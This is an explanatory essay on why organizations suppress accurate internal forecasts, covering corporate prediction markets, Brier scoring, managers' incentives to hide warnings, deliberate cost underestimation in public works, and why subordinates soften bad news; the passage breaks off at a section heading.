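# Why organizations suppress accurate internal forecasts that threaten the people who own the official judgment

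## What does it mean for an organization to suppress an accurate forecast?

People inside an organization often disagree with its official forecasts. Programmers may doubt their company's promised ship date, analysts may question the threat assessment their agency sends to ministers, and engineers may think a launch is more dangerous than the managers who approve it do. Researchers at an AI developer may likewise doubt the company's judgment that a new model is safe to release. An organization suppresses such an estimate when one of its members or rules keeps it from reaching the people who decide, or keeps them from taking it into account.

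A small example comes from Microsoft, which in the 2000s let groups of employees bet on when their own projects would ship. Henry Berg, who worked in the company's Information Markets Group, called the results of these schedule markets "extremely accurate, sometimes uncannily so" in *Prediction Markets at Microsoft* (2007). He also reported that some of the markets had undermined management, and that in one extreme case somebody shut a market down before its scheduled close. According to the notes of the *Conference on Corporate Applications of Prediction/Information Markets* (2007), where he spoke, Berg thought the method could work well enough to intimidate managers.

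Berg named no project, manager or price, did not say who closed the market or why, and conceded that Microsoft had too little data to score its markets properly. His account therefore does not establish that the staff knew the project was late, or that the betting stopped because the manager did not want to hear it. Many stories of ignored warnings have similar gaps, so the terms need careful definition.

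### Official and dissenting forecasts

An official forecast is the estimate an organization acts on, such as a ship date, a threat assessment or a finding that a model is safe to release. A dissenting forecast is an estimate from inside the organization that contradicts the official one. *Can Markets Predict the Future?*, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes an internal market at Siemens where employees' bets gave a software project no chance of arriving on time, while the firm's planning tools showed that the team could meet the deadline. If Siemens was acting on the planning tools' estimate, that estimate was the official forecast and the market price was the dissenting one.

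Strictly, the two did not contradict each other, since a team can be able to meet a deadline and still miss it. Official forecasts are often ambiguous in this way because they are also targets. Berg found that good project managers were reluctant to accept a schedule except as something they could control. A manager who announces the first of November may be predicting the date, promising it or urging the team to meet it, and only a prediction can be more or less accurate than someone else's.

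The owner of a judgment is the person or unit whose standing, budget or authority depends on the official forecast. The owner may not be the person who made the forecast. If an analyst draws up a schedule and a project manager promises it to a vice-president, the project manager owns it. If the vice-president then promises the same date to customers, the vice-president owns it too, and news of a delay threatens both of them.

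Suppression is any act or arrangement that stops people from making, passing on, recording or weighing a dissenting forecast, whether or not anyone intends that result. Weighing a forecast does not require acting on it. When Microsoft was starting its trials, Todd Proebsting, the researcher who led them, told Time in *The End Of Management?* that if a market showed a project running late, executives could ask what the traders knew that they did not. An executive who asks, listens to the answer and keeps the original date for stated reasons has not suppressed the forecast, even if the date later slips. Some forecasts can also go unused without any loss. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) points out that better information has little value unless it changes a decision, and that it can cost more to gather than it is worth. For example, a company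 that would do the same thing at a 30% chance of success as at 90% has little need to know which figure is right.

### How to score a forecast

The most common measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score. It goes back to *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), in which Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, sought an agreed scale for grading weather forecasts. In its usual form for yes-or-no events, the score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

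Suppose a company sets ten similar deadlines and meets three of them. Before each deadline, the managers put the chance of meeting it at 90%, and the staff put it at 30%.

| | Stated chance | Penalty for each of the 3 deadlines met | Penalty for each of the 7 deadlines missed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 90% | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 | (3 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.57 |
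| Staff | 30% | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 | (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21 |

A forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an automated forecasting system, also uses as a baseline. The managers did much worse than that, and the staff did a little better. The staff were also perfectly calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities matched how often the events happened. They said 30%, and 30% of the deadlines held. Calibration is valuable, but the staff gave the same answer every time and couldn't tell which three deadlines the company would meet. Someone who knew that in advance could have scored 0.

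If the company misses a single one of the ten deadlines, the managers score 0.81 on that deadline and the staff 0.09. If the company meets it, the managers score 0.01 and the staff 0.49. Whoever gave the actual outcome a higher probability gets the better score, regardless of their reasoning. Even if the staff's 30% is exactly right, the managers will score better three times in ten. A single miss is some evidence for the staff's forecast, since they thought it seven times as likely as the managers did (70% against 10%). But a manager can fairly reply that things with a one-in-ten chance do sometimes happen.

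The reply becomes less plausible as forecasts accumulate. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a paper on luck and skill in forecasting tournaments, gives a limit on the effect of luck. If δ is the typical (root-mean-square) gap between two people's forecasts and N is the number of events, the standard deviation due to luck in the difference between their average scores is less than δ/√N. The managers and the staff are 0.6 apart, so the limit is 0.6 for one deadline, about 0.19 for ten and 0.06 for a hundred. The gap between their actual scores is 0.36, which is well within the limit for one deadline but nearly twice the limit for ten. If every deadline had a 90% chance and the ten were independent, a company would meet three or fewer about once in 110,000 tries. Deadlines in one company are seldom independent, though. A single shortage of testers can delay all ten, in which case they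 provide less evidence than ten independent deadlines would.

Scores can also understate skill at forecasting rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 100 questions, half of them coin tosses and half about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who foresees every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses scores about 0.125. Another who knows nothing about the rare events but does somewhat better than chance on the coin tosses gets the better score, about 0.1. The disasters that make ignored warnings famous are rare, and some have happened only once, so no score can show who judged them better. One has to look at the grounds each side had for its judgment.

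Staff do not usually volunteer probabilities, and a prediction market is one way to elicit them. The organizer issues a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Anyone who thinks the event is 70% likely expects to gain by buying the contract below 70 cents or selling it above. As people trade on what they know, the price settles where buyers and sellers balance. In Yagudin and colleagues' example, a price of 54 cents is interpreted as a probability of 54%.

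The same device can cover a range of dates. *Bet on It!* (Cherry, 2007) describes a 2004 Microsoft market in which employees could bet on six outcomes, from a launch before November to one after February. Office markets have few traders, so a buyer may not find a seller. *Corporate Applications of Prediction Markets* (Berg and Proebsting, 2009), in the Journal of Prediction Markets, explains Microsoft's remedy, a program that will trade at any time, raises the price of an outcome as people buy it, and keeps the prices of all the outcomes adding up to one. The accuracy of the price still depends on what the traders know. Berg found that the accuracy of Microsoft's markets on matters other than schedules varied with how much the traders knew and how many took part.

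### The forms suppression takes

In the mildest cases of suppression, nobody asks the question. In *The Emergence of Prediction Markets Within Business Firms*, the economist Paul Rhode (2009) thought it mattered a great deal who decides which questions employees get to answer. He expected senior executives to welcome forecasts of whether a deadline will hold or how demand will grow, but to be less glad of a market on how soon the company president will lose the job or when mass layoffs will begin. An organization can avoid such questions without anyone forbidding them. One objection Berg listed was "We already have adequate forecasts", which may be an evasion and may also be true.

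More often someone does form an estimate, but it gets vaguer as it moves up the hierarchy. The staff's 30% becomes "a challenging date" in the team leader's report and "on track, with some risks" in the department's. Koleman Strumpf, the economist who edited the special issue of the Journal of Prediction Markets, traced this to an ordinary function of hierarchy. Executives cannot read everything, so firms have middle managers decide what to pass on, and those managers can also hold back whatever reflects badly on them. It is hard for an outsider to tell whether a manager was summarizing sensibly or softening the forecast to protect themselves.

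A forecast can also reach a decision-maker unaltered and make no difference. Fortune's *How employees who bet can guide a company's future* (2010) describes a trial market that Crowdcast, a start-up, ran for the maker of a household lubricant. Employees bet on sales, new customers and the price of oil at the end of the month, and their forecasts were more accurate than the company's official forecast on every measure. Crowdcast lost the contract because the head of sales, a veteran of 20 years, ignored the results. The story comes from the disappointed vendor and covers only a handful of quantities in one short trial. The trial was also over by then, so the head of sales had no live forecast to act on. Still, the case shows that a decision-maker can hear the evidence in full and carry on as before without concealing anything.

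Discontinuing the method goes further, because it prevents future forecasts as well as removing the one that gave offence. The closed market at Microsoft is an example if it was closed because of what the traders were predicting. Companies also drop forecasting methods because they are expensive or dull, or because nobody found a use for them, so the end of a trial is not in itself a sign of suppression.

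The most severe form of suppression is punishing the forecaster. Strumpf argued that employees have little incentive to make reports that conflict with their managers' views partly because they risk punishment, and that anonymous trading might help for the same reason. A reprimand or a lost promotion can also discourage colleagues who see it from reporting unwelcome forecasts.

Milder forms of suppression leave less evidence. Firing someone produces letters and sometimes a lawsuit, and people remember trading in a prediction market that was cancelled, but a question nobody asked leaves no trace. The recorded cases are therefore skewed towards severe ones, and counting them is a poor way to estimate how often suppression happens.

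### Four tests for a case of suppression

The economist Robin Hanson, whose work underlies the trading program that Microsoft used, replied to Berg at the 2007 conference. Hanson (2007), in *Discussion of Microsoft PredictionPoint*, found it striking that schedule markets did so well and aroused so little interest, and offered eight explanations. In some of them somebody has something to lose: the markets threaten the existing forecasting experts, for instance, or adopting them would amount to admitting that the group is doing badly. Others involve no threatened owner at all, such as the possibility that the added accuracy was not worth the lost time, or that firms feared breaking insider-trading laws. Hanson's proposal for choosing among them was to work out where the explanations predict different things and then to code actual cases accordingly. Four tests do that job for the claim that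 organizations suppress good forecasts because they threaten the owner of the official one:

1. Someone inside the organization made the dissenting forecast before the outcome.
2. The dissenting forecast was better founded than the official one on what people knew at the time.
3. The owner of the official forecast knew of it.
4. Something the owner did, or a rule that protected the owner, stopped it.

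The forecast must have been made before the outcome was known, because people who know an outcome tend to remember having expected it. A dated memo, a recorded vote or a market price can show that it was. A recollection offered to an inquiry two years later is much weaker evidence.

Which estimate is better founded depends on the information each side had, how it reasoned from that information, and its past record if there is one, not on which turned out right. Staff who put the chance of an on-time release at 30% because the last seven all slipped, and because they know testing has not begun, have the better-founded estimate even if the team then works through three weekends and ships on time. A pessimist who predicts failure for every project will eventually be right about one, but that does not make the forecast well founded.

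If the owner never knew of the forecast, the threat it posed cannot explain the owner's behaviour. Staff may have kept quiet out of fear, or a message may have gone to the wrong office. Either can still be suppression in the wide sense, which does not require intent, but the explanation would be different. Requiring that the owner or a protective rule stopped the forecast excludes cases where it got a fair hearing that ended in disagreement, or where it simply lapsed. A protective rule, such as one that lets only the project manager report on the schedule to executives, can stop a warning without anyone invoking it against that warning.

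Cases that pass these strict tests are good evidence that suppression happens. A shortage of such cases would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the tests will nearly always miss the mildest form of suppression, in which nobody asked the question and there is usually no earlier forecast to find.

Berg's account of the Microsoft market provides only part of the evidence needed to call it suppression. The traders presumably produced a forecast before the outcome, but Berg did not report whether it contradicted the manager's date. The success of the company's other schedule markets is some reason to think the forecast was well founded. The manager could probably see the prices, because Berg listed the visibility of results to all participants among the drawbacks of schedule markets. Somebody certainly stopped the trading, but Berg did not say whether that person owned the ship date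 or whether the prices were the reason.

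## Why would a manager turn away a forecast better than their own?

A manager can have several reasons for closing a market like the one at Microsoft, and some of them apply even if the manager believes the forecast. Robin Hanson, who has tried to sell such markets to firms, reported in his 2011 Cato Unbound essay *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* that firms usually accepted his claim that the forecasts were cheap and more accurate, but usually weren't interested. His account is weak evidence, since people often agree politely with a sales pitch before they decline it. But if Hanson read the firms correctly, their managers were turning away forecasts they expected to be more accurate.

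### The lost excuse

One of Hanson's explanations is that managers want to avoid blame. In *Heads In The Sand*, he writes that managers of failed projects like to claim that the failure was unforeseeable and that the team did all it could. That defence works only if nobody can produce a credible warning that came in time to act on. A market price of 40 cents, dated three months before the deadline, is such a warning. The manager therefore has a reason to keep it from being recorded, even if they privately agree with the forecast.

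Suppose a project has a 40% chance of success. The manager gains 10 if it succeeds, loses 4 if it fails without warning, loses 12 if it fails after a public forecast of failure, and loses 3 by cancelling it. The firm gains 100 from success, loses 150 from failure and loses 10 from cancelling.

| | Manager, no public forecast | Manager, public forecast | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 4 = 1.6 | 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 12 = −3.2 | 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 150 = −50 |
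| Cancel | −3 | −3 | −10 |

Without a public forecast, the manager continues, because continuing yields 1.6 and canceling yields −3. With one, the manager cancels, because continuing now yields −3.2, slightly worse than −3. Publication therefore leaves the manager 4.6 worse off, and hiding the forecast leaves the firm 40 worse off. The manager may know in both cases that the chance is 40%, but the choice changes because a public forecast lets other people know it too.

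The firm and the manager also disagree at other odds. The firm does better by continuing only if the chance of success is above 56%. A manager with no forecast on record will continue if the chance is above about 7%, and one with a forecast on record will continue if it is above about 41%. Publishing the forecast therefore brings the manager much closer to the firm's threshold, though the manager will still continue projects with odds between about 41% and 56% that the firm would do better to stop.

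In this example, the heavy penalty for failing after a warning makes the manager cancel, but it also makes them want no warning. The firm could instead make cancelling less painful. If cancelling earned the manager 2, they would cancel with or without a public forecast and would gain nothing by hiding one.

In his blog post *Fail Faster*, Hanson argued that a manager's superiors often accept the bad-luck story instead of insisting on the forecast, because they don't want responsibility for failures on their watch either. He also explained why managers put up with some unwelcome measures, such as cost accounts. A manager who proposed cost accounts when no other firm kept them would seem to be accusing a colleague of theft, but when every firm keeps them, a manager who opposes them looks like the thief. Hanson hoped that prediction markets would one day be equally awkward to refuse.

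He has only weak evidence that managers fear the record. He observed that start-ups rarely return leftover cash to investors and that government agencies rarely recommend their own abolition. But founders and officials who sincerely believed in their work would behave the same way.

### Supporters and reputations

A forecast can also damage a project that is still under way. Hanson pointed out in his essay that large projects depend on coalitions that are hard to assemble, and that their champions are reluctant to let a late change in the forecast threaten that support. Suppose a new product needs engineers from one department, money from another and a sales campaign from a third, and each department head will commit only if the other two do. If the market's forecast falls from 70% to 50%, all three may still think the product is worth making. But each now has to wonder whether the others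 will pull out, and if one does, the rest have good reason to follow. The same forecast would have done much less harm a month before anyone had committed.

Hanson added that a project's champion may need a crowd of "yes-men" more than accurate feedback, because the crowd shows others that the project has enough backing. Such a manager could be convinced by a forecast and still want it kept quiet.

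Other managers have more to fear from the scoring than from any single forecast. People follow leaders partly because the leaders seem impressive, and a record of how a leader's forecasts turned out can make them seem less so. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) and the discussion that followed it applied this reasoning to famous pundits. A pundit who does badly in a forecasting contest loses some reputation, and so, probably, does one who does fairly well, because followers had expected better. The same applies to a minor expert inside a company, who may find it hard to outperform the junior assistants.

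Tetlock, a psychologist, had evidence for this. He had collected about 28,000 predictions from some 280 people who forecast politics and economics as part of their work. On average, their predictions were only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Hanson noted in the same discussion that Tetlock had to promise them anonymity before they would take part. A manager may well know their project better than those experts knew world politics. But the staff know the project too, so scoring their forecasts against the manager's could still embarrass the manager.

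### Forecasts that double as targets

When a ship date is also a target, an accurate estimate can make the team work less. Hanson argued that people often work hardest when they think the deadline is neither safe nor hopeless. He suggested that firms often prefer overconfident managers for a similar reason. These managers promise more than they can deliver, but they push their teams harder when they fall behind and get more done overall.

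A forecast can sometimes bring about the result it predicts. A team might have a 50% chance of meeting its date if everyone works weekends and a 20% chance if they don't, and its members might work weekends only if they think the date is realistic. Either forecast is then correct if the team believes it, because they will work weekends if the manager tells them 50% and stay home if they see a market price of 20 cents. In that case, the manager would improve the project's chances by closing the market. Doubting the date aloud would also make the team less likely to meet it, so colleagues may treat even well-founded doubt as disloyalty. But real teams seldom respond this strongly to a forecast, and a manager who defends closing the market on these grounds is usually guessing how the staff would react.

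People may also keep a bad forecast because they need a common assumption to plan around. Gardner and Tetlock retell a story about Kenneth Arrow, later a Nobel laureate in economics, who worked as a statistician for the US Army in the Second World War. Arrow found that the army's month-ahead weather forecasts were worthless and warned his superiors. He was told that the commanding general knew this but "needs them for planning purposes."

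### Shared denial

The managers described so far understand the forecast but reject it for other reasons. In *Groupthink* (2013), the Princeton economist Roland Bénabou modelled people who talk themselves out of bad news about a joint project. Everyone in the group sees the same news, good or bad. Each person then either accepts bad news or explains it away, and decides whether to keep putting in effort. People enjoy looking forward to success, so denial is pleasant at first, but it leads them to waste effort on a bad project. Each person's final payoff depends on both their own effort and everyone else's.

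Denial is contagious when continuing to work after bad news does more harm than good, even before counting the burden on the person working. Bénabou calls the value of this continued effort θL, so denial spreads when θL < 0. Colleagues who ignore the news and keep working then make the situation worse, which makes the truth more painful and gives each person a stronger reason to deny it. If θL is positive, their work does everyone some good, which makes the truth easier to face and others less likely to deny it.

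A stronger condition tells us when the same group could settle into either complete realism or complete denial:

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

Here q is the probability that the news is good, θH is the value of effort after good news, and 1 − α is the share of each person's payoff that depends on colleagues. The left side measures how tempting it would be to believe the better story even if colleagues' behaviour were fixed. The right side measures the harm colleagues do by carrying on.

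Suppose good news has a probability of 80%, and effort is worth 10 after good news and −10 after bad. The left side is 0.2 × 20 = 4 and the right side is 10 × (1 − α), so the condition holds if more than 40% of each person's payoff depends on the others. If effort is worth −5 after bad news instead, that share must exceed 60%.

Even when the condition is met, denial can last only if people care enough about feeling hopeful. Suppose effort costs 1, self-deception is free, and there is no discounting. If half of each payoff depends on colleagues, either realism or denial can last when people give hopeful feelings between about 0.55 and 0.60 of the weight they give the final payoff. If 80% depends on colleagues, the range falls to about 0.21 to 0.30. A much weaker wish to stay hopeful can then sustain denial, which is why Bénabou expected denial most in close groups whose members can't easily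 leave.

He also extended the model to a manager and workers. Workers may lose their jobs if the manager invests too optimistically, while the manager loses little if workers try too hard. When this imbalance is large enough, workers copy the manager's realism or denial but have little effect on it. In that case, if a manager who owns an official forecast denied a warning, the workers would ignore it too without being ordered to.

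The best evidence that such beliefs can be sincere comes from people who lost their own money. Bénabou cites research on mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities before the 2008 crisis. They were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market, and slower to sell as prices fell, than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. Employees of the investment bank Bear Stearns held 30% of its stock until the last day. People who knowingly deceived others would probably have protected themselves. But these managers and employees may simply have been wrong, and their losses don't show that denial passed from one colleague to another. Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied such wishful belief in a whole firm or market.

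### Deliberate understatement

Some forecasters know the likely figure and submit a more attractive one to get a project approved. The main evidence comes from Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar then at Aalborg University in Denmark, and his collaborators. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared actual costs with the estimates decision-makers had when they chose to build, for 258 transport projects in 20 countries worth about $90 billion. Actual costs were higher in 86% of cases, and the average overrun was 28%. Rail projects ran over by 45% on average, bridges and tunnels by 34%, and roads by 20%. Estimates had not improved in 70 years.

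From this, Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued by elimination. Honest technical mistakes should fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink as methods improve. Optimism should fade in a profession that has seen the same disappointment for decades. The remaining explanation was that forecasters had strong incentives to underestimate and faced weak penalties for doing so. They concluded that lying was the best explanation, but did not claim final proof that it was the main cause. They wrote that such proof would require questioning many forecasters about their intentions.

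Martin Wachs, a planning scholar in California, had already questioned a small number of American transit planners, who told him that they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One had repeatedly lowered the projected costs and raised the projected passenger numbers for a local politician who wanted a federal grant. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) quotes an account of what happened when the finished project cost more and carried fewer people than promised. The politician told the press that the staff had made a big mistake and that an elected official had to rely on their forecasts. Because nobody had published the planner's original figures, the politician could still use the excuse that Hanson described.

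In later interviews by Flyvbjerg's group, another planner said, "You will often as a planner know the real costs." The planner added that it was difficult to tell the politicians, because high costs reduce the chance of national funding. These admissions are much better evidence of intent than the overruns, but they can't show how common the practice is. Wachs acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial.

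A commentary in Access Magazine (2016) offered a rival explanation, that promoters sincerely convince themselves and then subconsciously arrive at the figures they need. Flyvbjerg's point about 70 years of experience does not rule this out, because a profession can have a long record of overruns while the mayor promoting a first tram line knows nothing about it. In their 2018 article, Flyvbjerg and colleagues accepted that delusion and deception can both occur in the same project. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) suggests that sincere optimism is the likelier source of bias in small projects, and deliberate misrepresentation the likelier source in big ones that top management watches closely. The overruns alone cannot confirm this, so it needs to be tested.

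*Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) showed that the way governments choose projects can also cause overruns, even when estimators are neither lying nor optimistic. Suppose 100 projects would each cost 100, and honest estimators put half of them at 80 and half at 120. The estimates are right on average, but if the government builds only the projects that look cheaper than 100, every one it builds will run over by 25%. Training estimators to be more honest would not reduce these overruns, which would continue for 70 years if the estimates stayed equally uncertain. This weakens the argument by elimination considerably, because honest errors need not balance out among projects chosen for their low estimates. But selection does not explain why planners told interviewers that they had altered the figures.

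Other critics, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, blame changes in a project's scope and complexity after approval, and prefer to measure overruns from the later date when contracts are signed. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that planners know such changes usually happen and could allow for them. They also defended the earlier date because it reflects what decision-makers knew when they chose to build, which is what matters here.

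The 86% figure doesn't apply to every kind of project. Alexander Budzier of Oxford draws on a much broader collection in the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026). He reports that half of projects finish at or under budget, but only 8% meet both budget and schedule. For Budzier, the biggest warning sign of a cost blowout is that the people involved call their project unique. This fits the sincere reading, since people who think their project has no precedent see no reason to look at other projects' results.

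### Should competition solve the problem?

The economist Arnold Kling objected to Hanson's essay at Econlib (2011), arguing that if accurate forecasts help a business, firms that refuse them should lose out to firms that use them. Some readers replied that competition can only select among existing firms, so it won't remove a weakness that all human managers share. Another suggested that an inspired workforce might be worth more than a somewhat better forecast. Hanson agreed with them and argued that if people reward managers for seeming impressive, each manager may be doing the best they can, even though everyone might be better off under a different arrangement.

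These replies explain how firms could keep refusing useful forecasts without going bankrupt, but they don't establish that the forecasts are useful. One reader, persuaded by Hanson, had tried betting markets in a company and dropped them because they took more management time than they were worth. The reader added that a public market usually exists already for important quantities such as the oil price. This is a single anonymous comment, but it describes a manager with no reputation to protect rejecting the method, as one would expect from Kling's objection.

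Competition also works slowly, and it acts on the firm, while a manager often makes the decision to hide a forecast. A firm that loses 40 on an occasional bad project can survive for years on its other business. Public agencies may have no competitors at all. Where projects compete for approval, competition can even reward the worst forecasts. American cities, for instance, compete for limited federal transit funding, so each has a reason to make its project look cheap. Flyvbjerg (2014), in *What You Should Know about Megaprojects and Why*, calls the result "survival of the unfittest".

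### Which motives can an organization defend?

A manager has the strongest case for turning away a better forecast when it threatens a target that the team's effort really depends on. As a rough guide, in Bénabou's model ignoring bad news helps a group on average only if continued effort is still worthwhile after the bad news. A sports team or a sales drive can meet that condition, but a bank piling up bad loans does not. In the model, denial always leaves a group worse off on average when θL, the return on effort after bad news, is negative. Even when a target is useful, the manager has no reason to keep the forecast from the executives who set the budget, since only the team needs to believe in the date.

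Protecting a coalition is defensible when a small or unreliable change in the forecast would drive away people who would all prefer to stay, but the project's owner usually decides which changes are small. Protecting a leader's authority could also help if staff work better for a leader they admire, but the leader can keep their admiration and let somebody else do the forecasting.

Hiding a forecast to preserve an excuse benefits the manager at the firm's expense, with one exception. Superiors sometimes punish anyone who went ahead after a warning, even if the gamble was sensible. If the manager in the example faced a penalty of 30 instead of 12 for failure after a forecast, they would cancel any project with less than a 67.5% chance of success, including some that the firm should continue. Hiding the forecast would then save some good projects, but it would also save bad ones, so the firm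 would do better to reduce the punishment.

Deliberately low cost estimates have had respectable defenders. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that if people knew the true cost of large projects in advance, nothing would get built. The Sydney Opera House cost about 15 times its estimate and is now one of the most recognizable buildings in the world. In a reply published by the Cato Institute, Flyvbjerg cites an evaluation that found the British economy would have been better off without the Channel Tunnel. Some planners told Wachs that low estimates save public money because contractors spend whatever is in the budget. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* replies that a false estimate can lead a government to build the wrong project, which wastes far more. A city that wins a federal grant with a low estimate may still benefit, at the expense of federal taxpayers and cities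 with better projects.

### How to tell the motives apart

Closing a prediction market or discarding a report looks much the same whatever the manager's motive. But managers with different motives should behave differently in other ways, particularly in whom they allow to see the forecast and when.

| Motive | What an observer should look for |
|---|---|
| Lost excuse | The manager will hear the forecast in private but opposes any record of it, even a sealed one that nobody opens until the project ends. |
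| Coalition | The manager accepts a sealed record, and accepts open forecasts before supporters commit, but not while supporters can still withdraw. |
| Authority | The manager opposes scoring their own forecasts against the staff's, even on unrelated subjects and even when the news is good. |
| Target | The manager shows superiors the forecast and prepares for delay, but keeps it from the team until effort can no longer change the result. |
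| Shared denial | The manager hears the forecast, explains it away, and stakes their own money or career on the official one. |
| Deliberate understatement | The promoter has a second, less flattering estimate. The gap is widest before approval and shrinks if the promoter must pay for overruns. |

One person can have several of these motives, and outsiders rarely have enough information to run such checks. They usually have to compare groups of projects, which is less conclusive. Flyvbjerg and colleagues noted that American states receive most highway money by formula, while rail lines, bridges and tunnels more often have to win a vote. Promoters of roads therefore have less to gain from a low estimate, and roads have the smallest overruns. But rail and tunnels may also be technically harder to estimate, and projects with low estimates are more likely to win approval whether those estimates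 are mistaken or dishonest. A researcher would need the planners' own working figures from before the vote to separate these explanations.

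## Why do people lower down soften or withhold bad news?

Staff often soften a forecast or keep it to themselves, so the manager who owns the official forecast may never see it or have the chance to reject it. This can happen even when the manager sincerely wants the truth.

### Guessing what the boss thinks

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) explains how a well-meaning boss can end up surrounded by flatterers. The problem begins when the boss has no facts to check a subordinate's work against. Suppose a boss asks an engineer how late a project will be. The answer will not be known for months, so the boss can only compare the engineer's figure with the boss's own rough estimate, and rewards the engineer for coming close to it. This rule is reasonable up to a point, because both people are estimating the same delay, and an engineer who has investigated carefully will usually land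 closer to the boss's figure than one who has not.

But the engineer can also come closer by guessing what the boss thinks. In a simplified version of the model, the engineer has a finding S about the delay and a guess H about the boss's estimate. If all the errors are independent, and nobody has any other information, the report that comes closest to the boss's estimate on average is

report = (1 − w)S + wH, where w = (σS² + σB²) / (σS² + σB² + σH²)

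Here σS is the typical error in the engineer's finding, σB is the typical error in the boss's estimate, and σH is the typical error in the engineer's guess about that estimate.

Suppose these errors are 3, 4 and 5 weeks. Then w is 25/50, or one half. An engineer who finds that the project will be ten weeks late, and guesses that the boss expects two, will report six. If the engineer knows the boss better, and the guess is typically off by only 2.5 weeks instead of 5, w rises to 0.8 and the reported delay falls to 3.6 weeks.

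The boss may know that the engineer shades reports, but cannot fully correct for it without knowing exactly what the engineer guessed. In the first case, the boss can at best recover the engineer's finding with a typical error of about 5.8 weeks instead of 3. In the second, the typical error is about 10.4 weeks.

The boss could remove the engineer's temptation to distort the report by paying the same regardless of its conclusion, but the engineer would then have no financial reason to investigate. Prendergast concluded that firms may do best to give up incentive pay in order to keep their workers honest. Workers' desire to conform also means firms are likely to make more decisions at the top.

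Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that firms can avoid this trade-off in theory. An optimally designed contract, which they called an integrity contract, can get the worker both to make the effort and to tell the truth. But many employees work for raises and promotions that depend on a boss's discretion, so a carefully designed contract is little help to them.

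Robin Hanson raised a different objection in *Why Yes Men*. In Prendergast's model, bosses should hide their own estimates until the report is in, because a worker who already knows the boss's figure can simply repeat it. Yet real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. Hanson suggested that they do so because their own superiors judge them in the same way. A manager looks incompetent when staff disagree, and so gains by letting them know what to say. One reader replied that disagreeing with management was more fashionable where they had worked, partly because engineers liked to look cleverer than their bosses. This is only one person's experience, but it is consistent with the model, since an engineer who gains more from colleagues' respect than from the boss's approval has little reason to conform.

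### Warnings that lead to action

Employees may also hold back a warning because the boss would act on it. In *Is no news bad news?*, Levitt and Snyder (1997) modelled a worker who learns early how likely a project is to succeed. They proved that the boss can get this information for free only if the boss will not act on it in a way that affects the outcome.

Suppose an engineer will earn a bonus of 10 if a project succeeds, and privately puts the chance at 30%. If the boss will only file the warning, the engineer still expects to earn 3 and loses nothing by speaking up. If the boss will cancel the project, speaking up costs the engineer that 3, so the boss must offer at least 3 for the warning. The boss therefore has to pay most for the warnings that would be most useful. But paying people to report that their projects are failing makes failure less unpleasant, which weakens their reason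 to work hard.

### Reluctance with nothing to lose

People are reluctant to pass on bad news even when no boss is involved. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect, short for "Mum about Undesirable Messages". In their 1970 experiment, participants learned that another participant needed to phone home about good or bad news, and they were more willing to say which kind it was when it was good. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* explains that they designed the experiment to exclude several other reasons for silence, such as the recipient's earlier behaviour, the relationship between the two people and any obvious reward or punishment for speaking.

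Later researchers found the same reluctance in other settings. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes an experiment in which researchers left apparently lost postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Finders returned more of the good-news cards than of the bad-news cards, except in Madrid. The difference appeared only when the message was important, so we can't assume that people overcome their reluctance when the news matters more.

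People may withhold bad news out of kindness as well as fear. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* describes an experiment in which 309 people had good or bad news for someone who contacted them in person, by text message or by email. They were more reluctant to share bad news than good news in all three channels, and the results fit a private worry about distressing the recipient better than a wish to look considerate. If the same is true at work, some employees will soften bad news for a boss they like.

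People who fear being blamed for bad news they deliver have some reason to. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on how people treat someone who brings bad news but did not cause it. In the first, as described in The Psychologist, participants could win an extra $2 depending on whether a research assistant drew an odd or an even number from a hat. The assistant handed the number to a colleague, who read it out. Participants who lost liked this colleague less than winners did, although the colleague had no influence over the draw.

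In further experiments, John and colleagues found that people did not extend this dislike to bystanders, and that it differed from their reaction to merely hearing something they disagreed with. The dislike was stronger when the bad news was unexpected, which is discouraging for a dissenting forecaster, because a warning is most useful when the boss does not expect it. The dislike also went along with a belief that the messenger had bad motives, and people disliked messengers less when they knew that the messengers meant well. This suggests that a boss who trusts an employee's intentions will take a warning better.

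These experiments cannot show how much a warning affects a career. The participants were mostly strangers with a few dollars at stake, or people imagining a situation, and their ratings of likeability don't show whether a boss would hold back a promotion. An employee can lose far more than a stranger's goodwill, but a boss who works with the same employees for years can also learn whose warnings come true, and may come to value them. The messengers in the experiments were also plainly innocent, whereas an engineer who reports a delay may have helped cause it and may be hiding a mistake.

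### Silence at work

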